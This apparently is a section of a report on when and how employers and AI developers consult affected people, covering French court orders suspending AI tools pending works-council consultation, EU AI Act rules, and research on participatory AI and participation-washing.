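Amsterdam's citizens' council advised the city to drop Smart Check, but the city piloted it anyway. French employers can also ignore the advice of their works councils, elected employee bodies with legal rights to be informed and consulted. But if an employer introduces a new technology before the council has given its opinion, a court may order the employer to suspend the technology. French judges have issued several such orders about AI tools since February 2025.

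These employers mostly used tools built on other companies' models, so consulting their staff could not affect the training. The employers still had to decide whether to introduce a tool, who would use it, and for what.

### A duty to wait

Under article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code, an employer with at least 50 staff must inform and consult the works council (*comité social et économique*) about the introduction of new technologies, and about any important change to working conditions or to health and safety. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), a court order in one of the AI cases, sets out the rules for this consultation. The consultation must come before the employer's decision. The employer must give the council precise written information, enough time to study it, and a reasoned reply to its comments, and must later explain what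 it did about the council's opinion. By default the council has one month to respond, or two if it appoints an expert, and the law treats silence as a negative opinion.

An employer can still go ahead after a negative opinion, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, with no share in the decision. Unlike most consultations that AI companies have run, however, it can be enforced in court. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for labour disputes, confirmed that a judge in urgent proceedings can order an employer to hold a consultation it has skipped and can suspend the measure in the meantime.

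### The Nanterre pilot

*Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes a dispute that began after a company told its works council in January 2024 that it planned to deploy several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked to be consulted, but the company replied that it only had to inform the council. The council sued on 17 June. On 26 September the company gave in and opened a consultation, but employees were already using some of the tools. On 19 November the council went back to court, complaining that the company had not waited for its opinion and asking for more time and information.

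The company answered that it was only testing the applications and had not yet deployed them. This defence has some merit, because an employer may need a trial to find out whether it has a project worth presenting, and a council can give better advice about a tool that somebody has tried.

The Nanterre court did not rule out such trials, but on 14 February 2025 (no. 24/01457) it found that this pilot, which had lasted several months, was not one. Everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, which checks documents for forgery, and the company had trained its whole communications department to use Synthesia, which generates videos. The judge called this "a first implementation" of the applications under consultation.

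The court suspended the project until the consultation ended and set a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation, for up to ninety days. It also awarded the council €5,000 in damages. The council had asked for €50,000 a day and €10,000 in damages. The suspension probably mattered more to both sides than the money, although it came 13 months after the council first heard of the tools. Neither law firm names the company.

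### Is AI a new technology?

The next case concerned two trade press employers, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, subsidiaries of Infopro Digital that publish titles such as L'Usine nouvelle and Le Moniteur. According to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by staff representatives published by the journalists' union SNJ, management had run working groups on generative AI for more than a year without involving the representatives, and had encouraged staff to use AI tools without training. It refused to consult the councils because it considered generative AI neither a new technology nor likely to affect jobs or the organisation of work.

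On 15 July 2025 the Créteil court (no. 25/00851) held that AI was a new technology and that this could not seriously be disputed. The judge also found that the tools were likely to affect journalists' working conditions, because they could improve an article's style, transcribe recordings, summarise texts and draft articles from the transcripts. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the decision was the first in which a French judge expressly classed an AI tool as a new technology under article L.2312-8.

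The court suspended the tools until the consultation was over, with a penalty of €1,000 a day, and awarded each council €5,000. The judge refused the staff representatives' request to suspend the working groups as well, although the representatives said they had won "all along the line". The refusal was reasonable, since a working group can discuss a tool without anyone having to work with it.

The Paris Court of Appeal took the same view of AI on 21 May 2026 (no. 25/13232), in a case described in Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). A specialist media company had adopted a policy on the use of general tools such as ChatGPT. It had also put its own editorial assistant on the intranet, where staff could use it to transcribe recordings, correct or rephrase texts and find headlines. The company sounds very like Infopro,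 but the law firm does not name it or the lower court.

The appeal judges ruled that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. It did not matter that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative. If it had, the duty to consult would have meant little, because by 2026 nearly every office employer could have found someone on staff who used a chatbot. The court suspended the tools until the company had completed a consultation.

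### Upgrades, staff appraisals and Copilot

Not every new AI tool requires a consultation. France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, won half of its case over two tools in Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). Raiponse, a chatbot that answered simple questions about matters such as leave, had been in use since 2022, when the works council gave an opinion on it. In March 2025 the company replaced the chatbot's older language software with a large language model. MedIAGen, a platform that gave secure access to generative AI tools and let employees build their own assistants, had about 800 users, and the company planned to offer it to all staff.

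The judge treated the new Raiponse as an upgrade. It covered more topics and gave fuller answers, but nobody had shown that it changed anyone's work. The council worried that wrong answers might lead employees to give up rights. The judge replied that the old version was right only about 85% of the time, so that risk was not new.

This exemption could become important because suppliers often replace the model inside a product. An employer that has consulted on a simple chatbot may be able to give it a far more capable model without consulting again, as long as the purpose stays the same. France Télévisions also told the court that it could not return to the old version because the supplier had stopped maintaining it. The judge did not have to rule on that argument, but if a supplier retires the old version before a works council considers the change, the employer may be unable to reverse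 it.

MedIAGen did require a consultation. The company said MedIAGen was optional and merely gave employees safer access to tools they were already using. But the judge pointed to company documents in which it had promised greater efficiency and assistants that would automate everyday tasks. The court suspended the deployment, with a penalty of €1,500 a day, but awarded no damages because the company's legal position, though wrong, had been arguable.

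In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau objects that the judge ordered this consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. The judge had admitted that the platform's effects were not precisely known, but Loiseau argues that 800 people had used it for months, which was long enough to identify some. The objection is fair against a council that can't say what it fears. But the employer was much better placed than the council to study those users, and one purpose of consultation is to make employers share what they know.

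CS Group, an information technology company with nearly 2,000 employees in France, wanted to replace Whoz, a program for recording employees' skills and producing their CVs, with two others, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. In January 2026, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre ordered a consultation and suspended the deployment, which the company had already put on hold while it waited for the ruling. The court accepted that Whoz already used AI and that the new programs did not seem to do substantially more, but it based its decision on how the company would use them. Only two business units had used Whoz, whereas the new programs would cover everyone. Managers would also use the data in annual appraisals, in choosing people for projects and in planning training.

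Two weeks later, on 10 February 2026, a Paris judge ruled against a works council over Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work (no. 25/57412). CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* explains that the council had tried to get itself consulted by appointing an expert. The judge annulled the appointment because the employer was running a four-month trial with volunteers and had not decided to deploy the tool, and because the trial was not tied to particular tasks or jobs and so had very little effect on working conditions. The council feared that jobs would disappear or become more intense, but the judge considered this hypothetical and added that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health.

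| Decision | Tool | Consultation required? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Finovox, Synthesia and others | Yes | Whole departments had access or training |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI for the trade press | Yes | Likely effect on journalists' work |
| Paris, September 2025 | New version of Raiponse | No | Upgrade of a chatbot the council had considered |
| Paris, September 2025 | MedIAGen | Yes | First introduction, for all staff |
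| Nanterre, January 2026 | Napta and Cornerstone Skills | Yes | Wider coverage and use in appraisals |
| Paris, February 2026 | Copilot 365 | No | Short voluntary trial with little effect |
| Paris (appeal), May 2026 | Editorial assistant | Yes | Likely to change staff's tasks |

The decisions are more consistent than they look. An employer may try out a tool with volunteers for a fixed time, but training whole departments on it does not count as a trial. Making a tool optional does not remove the duty to consult if the employer offers it to everyone, as with MedIAGen. The effect on people's work matters most, and a modest program that feeds into appraisals can have a greater effect than a powerful general assistant.

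The Copilot council may also have chosen the wrong legal ground. It argued that the tool was an important change to working conditions, or to health and safety. If it had relied on the introduction of a new technology, it could have cited the MedIAGen ruling, in which the judge required only a likely effect on workers, not an important one. CMS thinks the council would have lost anyway because it had identified no concrete effect. CMS, which advises employers, complains in *Déploiement de l'IA* that judges have sometimes stretched the law in these cases.

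### What happened at Infopro afterwards

The fullest record of what followed a suspension comes from Infopro. SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), another statement by the staff representatives, reports that management disabled only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi, and did so in late August, more than a month after the order. The consultation began in late September. Over two months, an expert firm appointed by the councils studied how staff used AI. It concluded that the company's plan was largely incomplete and employees were poorly informed and untrained.

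Both councils gave negative opinions. They wanted a charter on the use of AI and regular consultations as the project developed. Management refused both requests but promised a training plan, which the representatives feared would be far too small. Management then reopened the two tools.

This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the representatives had no reason to invent a concession. The training plan is the change most likely to have resulted from the consultation, because the representatives had complained in July about the lack of training and the experts had confirmed it. Infopro might have trained its staff anyway, as employers often do with new software. As far as anyone has reported, the tools themselves came back unchanged after about three months.

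On 4 May 2026 Infopro announced that it would abolish the posts of its 19 permanent copy editors, who check, correct and lay out articles. It planned to create five posts for editors who would work with AI across 26 titles. In SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge* (2026), the representatives noted that Infopro had denied that AI was a new technology but was now citing "technological change" to justify redundancies. Infopro also blamed falling print sales. *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (Bouvines, 2026) reports that the company demonstrated the tool only after it had opened the redundancy plan. A union delegate who watched the demonstration said that the tool lengthened an article when asked to rewrite it, and that its fact-checking consisted of highlighting the facts.

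Gisi's council went to court again in July, this time citing risks to employees' health and safety. It argued that Gisi had never simulated the new way of working and so could not know how much checking the remaining journalists would have to do. In September the Créteil court suspended the reorganisation and the dismissal of Gisi's eight copy editors (Boursorama, *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*, 2026). Paquette (2026), in *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA*, explains that Gisi must first test the tool in real conditions and produce trial issues, to confirm which of the copy editors' tasks the tool can take over. The penalty for disobeying is €8,000 a day for three months, eight times the 2025 daily rate.

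This second order goes further than the first. In 2025 the judge asked only whether Infopro had consulted its staff, and once it had, it was free to proceed. In 2026 Gisi had to produce evidence that its plan would work. Poor test results could change the plan, which the councils' negative opinions did not. But the order does not forbid the redundancies, and it rests on the protection of health and safety, not on the councils' right to give an opinion about AI. In October Monnier (2026) reported in *Médias : la bataille des salariés d'Infopro contre l'agent IA de la direction* that the courts had so far sided with the staff.

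No comparable account has appeared of what happened afterwards at France Télévisions, CS Group or the company in the first Nanterre case. Employers may have quietly changed a setting or dropped a use after hearing their councils, but the minutes that would show this have not been published. On the public evidence, the duty to consult has secured delays, information and one promise of training, but no AI tool is known to have been changed or abandoned because of a council's opinion.

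### How early is early enough

French courts have a fairly strict test of when consultation is due. As the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris summarised it, the council must give its opinion before management commits firmly enough to affect how the company runs. This applies even if the practical details are still open, when discussing them later could no longer reopen the decision in principle. If a project involves a series of decisions, the council must be consulted before each one. Applied to an AI company, this test would require a consultation before every step of a staged release.

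Whenever a French judge found that an AI tool required consultation, the consultation was late by this standard. Loiseau asks when a consultation becomes too late to be worth holding. There is little point in consulting staff about an office move after the company has moved, but a company can switch off an AI tool, so its staff's advice can still make a difference. Loiseau concludes that a judge should suspend a tool only if the employer can still take account of the works council's opinion and correct how it uses the tool.

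Suspension does not put everything back as it was, though. By the time a judge intervenes, the employer may have trained its staff and signed contracts with suppliers. CS Group's licence for Whoz expired on 7 November 2025, more than a month before the court heard the case, so the company could no longer simply keep the old program.

English law focuses on the state of the proposal. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a case about school closures, the High Court accepted four requirements for a fair consultation. It must take place while proposals are still formative, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them adequate time. The public body must then conscientiously take the responses into account. It may have a preferred option, so a working model would not by itself make a consultation unlawful. The consultation could be unlawful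 if officials had already decided to use the model.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in *R (Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Haringey had lost some of its funding for council tax relief and asked residents about a plan to pass the cut on to people who received the relief. It implied that there was no alternative, although it could have raised council tax, used its reserves or cut other services. The court held that the consultation was unfair because Haringey should have mentioned these options and said why it had rejected them. Many AI consultations would struggle to meet that standard. OpenAI's survey on chatbot behaviour asked people to rank prepared answers and did not present other ways of running the service. But these rules bind public bodies, not private companies, and a breach doesn't always lead a court to undo the decision. Haringey's scheme had been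 running for more than a year by then, and the Supreme Court declined to order a new consultation.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental matters, has the strictest timing requirement of these rules. For decisions on projects such as large power stations, governments must let the public participate early, "when all options are open". Read literally, that phrase includes the option of not building the project. Authorities must take due account of the public's comments, but they still make the final decision. The treaty does not cover software releases, but if a similar rule covered AI models, developers would have to start consulting before pre-training.

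### A right to be heard and a right to refuse

All of these rules give people a right to be heard, but however early the consultation takes place, the body that holds it can still do what it had planned. When people have a right to refuse, the decision-maker needs their agreement and may have to offer something to get it.

German works councils have such a right over some technology. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer who goes ahead without agreement risks an injunction. If the two sides cannot agree, either can call in a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces their agreement, so neither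 side can settle the matter alone.

With CS Group's skills software, a French council can recommend that managers keep the data out of annual appraisals, and the employer must give reasons if it refuses. A German council could make that exclusion a condition of its agreement. The employer would then have to accept the condition, offer something else, or persuade the neutral chair that the data belongs in appraisals.

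However, the German right to refuse is narrower than the French right to be heard. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. Employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, so the employer could not monitor what they did there. A tool that threatens jobs but records nothing about individuals may also fall outside this part of section 87. German councils still have a right to be informed and consulted when an employer plans to use AI, which puts them much closer to the French position.

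There is also a case against giving employees a power of refusal, since current staff could use it to hold back a tool that would help customers or future employees. Conciliation reduces that risk because the council has to convince an outsider. Neither country's works councils represent everyone a tool affects. The people whose documents Finovox checks and the readers of L'Usine nouvelle took no part in these consultations.

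### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but the Act gives workers no right to refuse the system and no new right to be consulted. High-risk uses include recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, and the evaluation of performance. CS Group's programs might well qualify because of their role in appraisals, but an assistant that suggests headlines probably would not. According to a recital quoted by Ogletree Deakins, the Act leaves existing national duties to inform and consult workers in place, so French employers cannot replace a consultation with a notice.

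Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers do not have to assess the tools their staff use in this way. Another recital suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it.

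Both duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including those at work. Since February 2025, the Act has also imposed a stronger rule, a ban on AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work. The ban has exceptions for medical or safety reasons, but consultation does not exempt an employer from it.

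French employees will have to rely mainly on the Labour Code until the end of 2027, and they are still using it. On 30 September 2026, the union CFE-CGC began a formal dispute procedure at RATP, the Paris public transport operator. According to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026), the union alleges that the company failed to consult elected staff representatives about AI.

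## What research finds about involving people late

French judges expect an employer to consult its works council before management commits itself. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why the right moment is hard to choose. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

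Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this dilemma and recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct. By that standard, hosting a model is safer than publishing its weights.

### How training changes the decision

An invented example shows how much the timing can matter. A company expects a benefit of 100 from a model. Training the model will cost 60, and releasing it will cost another 10. Assume for now that the company counts all the harm the model would do as its own cost.

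Before training, the company expects to have 30 left after paying for training and release, so it should stop if it expects harm above 30. After training, it has already spent the 60 and release costs only 10 more, so it should stop only if it expects harm above 90. Suppose it expects harm of 20 until a consultation persuades it to expect 45.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 100 |
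| Costs still to pay | 70 | 10 |
| Harm that would stop the project | More than 30 | More than 90 |
| Decision if expected harm is 20 | Go ahead | Release |
| Decision if expected harm is 45 | Stop | Release |

The same advice would stop the project before training but not afterwards, even if the company is neither stubborn nor cynical. With harm of 45, training and releasing the model makes an overall loss of 15, so the company should never have trained it. Once the model is trained, however, abandoning it would mean a loss of 60, so releasing it is the better choice.

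Early consultation also has a weakness, the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. Before training, people have no model to try, so they may not foresee harm of 45. If they can raise the estimate of harm only to 28, the company will still go ahead.

Companies also rarely bear all the harm their products do. Suppose a filter costs 8 and prevents harm of 20. Society gains from it, but the company saves only the part of the harm it would have paid for through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If that part is 30%, the filter saves the company 6, which is less than it costs. The company gains from the filter only if it would have paid for more than 40% of the harm.

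A consultation can lower that threshold by showing that the filter does more good than the company thought. If the filter prevents harm of 40, the company needs to bear only 20% of that harm. But making the company bear a larger share usually takes laws, lawsuits or bad publicity. This may partly explain why OpenAI gave more to film studios than to Sora's artist testers.

Consulting earlier does not solve this problem. A company that bears half the harm counts a harm of 45 as 22.5, so it would start training despite the advice. Earlier advice does help with safeguards that are part of training. Filtering the training data might cost 8 at the start, but doing it afterwards means retraining the model for about 60, which is more than the harm of 20 it would prevent.

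If real companies reason like this, late consultation should lead to cheap safeguards more often than to cancelled releases.

### When developers ask, and whom

Surveys and interviews suggest that most developers consult at a stage when only small changes are likely. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector with practice, which they studied by surveying 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewing ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to give affected people more power over decisions. Only 11% of the workers surveyed gave this as a reason, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs.

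Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late, typically once the company had something to show. None had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people, though three had asked outsiders whether a purpose chosen by management was worth pursuing.

The companies also tended to ask customers rather than everyone affected. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Respondents were not significantly more likely to consult a group their system affected than one it did not.

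Legal duties mattered more. Only 28% of respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons. One interviewee had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". In the invented example, such a company would buy the filter only after journalists had found the harm.

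The respondents worked on many kinds of AI, were mostly men in Britain, and came largely from a paid survey panel. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who already cared about it. If so, ordinary practice could be worse than these results.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) covers larger AI companies and draws on interviews with nine industry practitioners and three outside experts. The practitioners liked the idea of public participation but described small, scattered projects that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. The work was expensive, and often nobody was clearly responsible for it.

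Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, and one interviewee said details of their methods might count as intellectual property. The public record is therefore unreliable, since it may leave out consultations that changed a company's plans as well as ones the company ignored.

These interviews ended in January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI ran their large public exercises, so their findings on how often laboratories consult the public are out of date. Their findings on decision-making power are less dated, because the companies still chose which advice to follow in those later exercises.

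Academic researchers also seldom consult people early. In the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, every project let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing which data it should consider, and eight involved them to shape the project's scope and purpose.

None of the projects that Delgado and colleagues found let participants rule out AI. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because they looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have produced one. It is more worrying that 57 of the 68 projects that asked about preferences or values met the participants only once, so those participants had no chance to see how the researchers had interpreted their advice and object if they disagreed.

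None of these three studies compares early and late consultation on otherwise similar systems. They show that late consultation often coincides with small changes, but a company may consult late because it does not want to change much. In that case, persuading it to consult earlier would achieve little. Mushkani's catalogue of participatory projects cannot settle whether timing itself matters either, because it leaves out projects that gave outsiders no influence.

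### Governments asking about AI

Governments have published more of what people told them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three consultations on AI policy.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with openly available weights | Draft roadmap for ethical AI | Discussion paper on responsible AI |
| Time allowed | Five weeks in 2024 | Just over a week in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
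| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Visible result | A report that mentioned the comments but not their effect | A final roadmap with the draft's structure and content | A temporary group of expert advisers |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response. Colombia's consultation was the most obviously late. The ministry consulted academics and industry leaders before it released the draft, then invited comments from everyone else two days after the release. It published the final version six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but it did not point out any changes in the final roadmap.

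Australia consulted people at an earlier stage, with a discussion paper instead of a nearly finished plan, and its consultation is the only one with a traceable result. That fits Collingridge's argument, but timing is only one possible explanation. Australia also allowed more time and held a town hall and several roundtables. During the same months, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, and the report may have made people more eager to respond.

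A government may also have listened to comments even if it did not change its plan. For instance, many anonymous American commenters strongly supported open models, and if officials already agreed with them, those comments gave them no reason to change anything. Aaronson and Moreno's complaint that officials did not show how they had used the comments is stronger, because a government can show this even when it keeps its original plan.

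### Before and after a draft rule

Research on American regulation offers more detailed evidence about timing. A federal agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and then issues a final version. The draft is a little like a trained model. Officials may have worked on it for years, and courts are often critical if the final rule goes beyond the draft's scope. An agency that wants a very different rule may have to publish a new draft and invite comments again.

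Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied the period before the draft, using 19 transport rules for which agencies had taken the unusual step of inviting comments at the outset. Yackee's team surveyed 133 of the commenters by telephone and checked whether each agency had moved in the direction the commenter wanted, towards more or less regulation. About 39% of those who answered had also talked to officials off the record. In a statistical model, their estimated chance of getting the direction they wanted was 82%, compared with 58% for the others.

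The difference is large, but the conversations may not have caused all of it, because officials may have talked more readily to people they already agreed with. The measure was also crude, because a commenter who wanted less regulation counted as successful even if the agency dropped a requirement other than the one they disliked.

A larger study, *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), compared participation before and after the draft for 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution.

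| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Share of comments on the draft | 81% | 4% |

The EPA needed technical information that industry could supply. One corporate official quoted in the study spent about nine months leading work on the company's own 300-page draft regulation. The company gave it to the agency before official drafting had really begun. Public interest groups may not have known that the EPA was planning a rule.

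Even at the draft stage, the EPA made changes in response to an average of 13 of the 22 significant issues that commenters raised per rule. Late consultation can therefore change a decision, at least when the people consulted have the money and expertise to take part. But 83% of the significant changes weakened the rule. The agency turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of those to strengthen one.

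One possible reason is that an agency can delete a requirement more safely than it can add one, because people may complain that a new requirement took them by surprise. AI developers also find it easier to remove things late, since blocking a function takes less work than retraining the model. In their case, removing a function often protects the public.

Wagner and colleagues warn that the law students who classified the changes often disagreed, especially about those that favoured the public interest. The classification also did not reliably separate large changes from small ones. Because the researchers had no earlier text to compare with the draft, they could measure who contacted the agency beforehand but not who influenced the draft. Neither their study nor Yackee's directly shows that early advice has more influence than late advice.

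The two studies suggest that earlier consultation will not automatically be fairer. In Yackee's sample, similar numbers of people from government bodies, business and other organisations had private contact with officials, but industry dominated the early work on the EPA rules. If AI companies consulted before training, large customers and business partners would be most likely to hear about it in time. Affected groups would need to know that a project was planned, and many would need money to take part.

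The threat of a lawsuit may also help explain industry's success. *Rulemaking in the Shade* reports that petitions or lawsuits followed 22% of the EPA rules, and that industry filed about twice as many as public interest groups. Wagner later found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8% of the rules. But the threat can still matter, because an agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to satisfy the likely plaintiff in advance. People who comment on a company's AI model usually can't make that threat.

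### Participation-washing

Some critics think that consulting people without giving them influence is worse than not consulting them at all. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Sloane, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or test a model are doing work, often without pay or recognition. If a company presents this work as giving them a voice, it gains legitimacy without giving them any power, which the paper calls participation-washing. Sora's artist testers made a very similar complaint.

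Some people inside companies share the worry, and two interviewees in the study by Groves and colleagues used the term themselves. One recalled an order to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. An interviewee in the study by Kallina and colleagues described similar pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". These accounts show that some managers wanted approval instead of advice, but there are too few interviews to estimate how many.

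One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that by "participatory" they might mean only two hours with people, but that this was better than nothing. That is probably true if the people learn how little they can change and remain free to object elsewhere, but the consultation may be worse than nothing if the company then cites it as a reason to dismiss their objections.

The charge of participation-washing can also be unfair, since a developer may weigh advice seriously and reject it for good reasons. A consultation can improve both a product and the company's image, as the work with blind testers of GPT-4V probably did. It is more useful to judge a consultation by whether the advice could still have changed the decision when the developer asked for it. In the invented example, asking whether to release the trained model has little point if nobody expects harm anywhere near 90. The company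 could still honestly ask which safeguards to add, as long as it told people it had already decided to release the model.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that better consultations will be enough, because companies choose the questions and judge which recommendations are feasible. They also want affected people to be able to challenge a company's decisions from outside. This requires ways to organise, independent information about the systems, and a separation of powers, so that a company does not both make all the rules and judge every complaint. Such challenges can continue after release, when new uses and harms appear, but they take time and money that many affected groups do not have.

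### Models without a fixed purpose

Deciding whom to consult is hard when a model can be used for almost anything. Cohen and Suzor point out that the affected public changes as people find new uses for the model. One practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful impact.

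In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model that is supposed to suit every use. They propose that people also take part at two more specific levels. People in a field such as clinical care or journalism would develop shared tools and rules, and a community would shape one particular use. For example, patients' groups and hospitals could agree on tests for any medical assistant, so that they would not have to restart the discussion for each new product.

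Under this proposal, consultation can come late for a model's developer but early for a hospital considering the finished model. The developer has already paid to train the model, but the hospital has not yet bought licences, trained staff or reorganised its wards, so patients could still persuade it not to adopt the tool. French works councils are in a similar position when their employer consults them before introducing a model developed elsewhere.

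But local consultation cannot reach everyone. Another practitioner in the Groves study was concerned about people whose old online posts and pictures had become training data, and who could not have known in 2007 that a company would use them this way. Training affects these people whatever a hospital later does with the model, so the developer would have to ask them before pre-training.

### What late advice is good for

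Consulting people late does have advantages, because they can usually judge a working system better than a description of one. A practitioner on a product team told Groves and colleagues that clear goals led to much clearer feedback. Blind testers of GPT-4V could say exactly what they lost when the descriptions of faces were removed, which they might not have predicted from a list of functions.

But this is a reason to show people something concrete, and a developer can often do that without waiting for the new model, by letting them try an older model or a mock-up of the product. The argument for waiting is strongest when training gives a model an ability that no earlier model had, because nobody can demonstrate that ability in advance.

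Late advice can also inform the next model. If the company in the invented example plans a successor with the same costs and benefits, it has not yet spent the second 60, so harm above 30 is again enough to stop the project. The company knows from the first consultation to expect harm of 45. A small real example is Anthropic's principle on disability rights, which came from a public exercise and went into a later model.

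For late advice to shape the next model regularly, somebody at the company has to keep it and bring it up when planning begins. The interviews by Groves and colleagues give little reason to expect that, since responsibility for consultation projects was often unclear. The advice may also no longer fit if the next model has different abilities. Improving a successor does not help people the first model has already harmed, and that model may go on harming them if the developer published its weights.

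A company would solve some of these problems by consulting the same people again before training the successor. They would have experience of a real system, and the company would still have a decision to make. OpenAI went back to many of its survey participants, but not to ask whether it should train another model.
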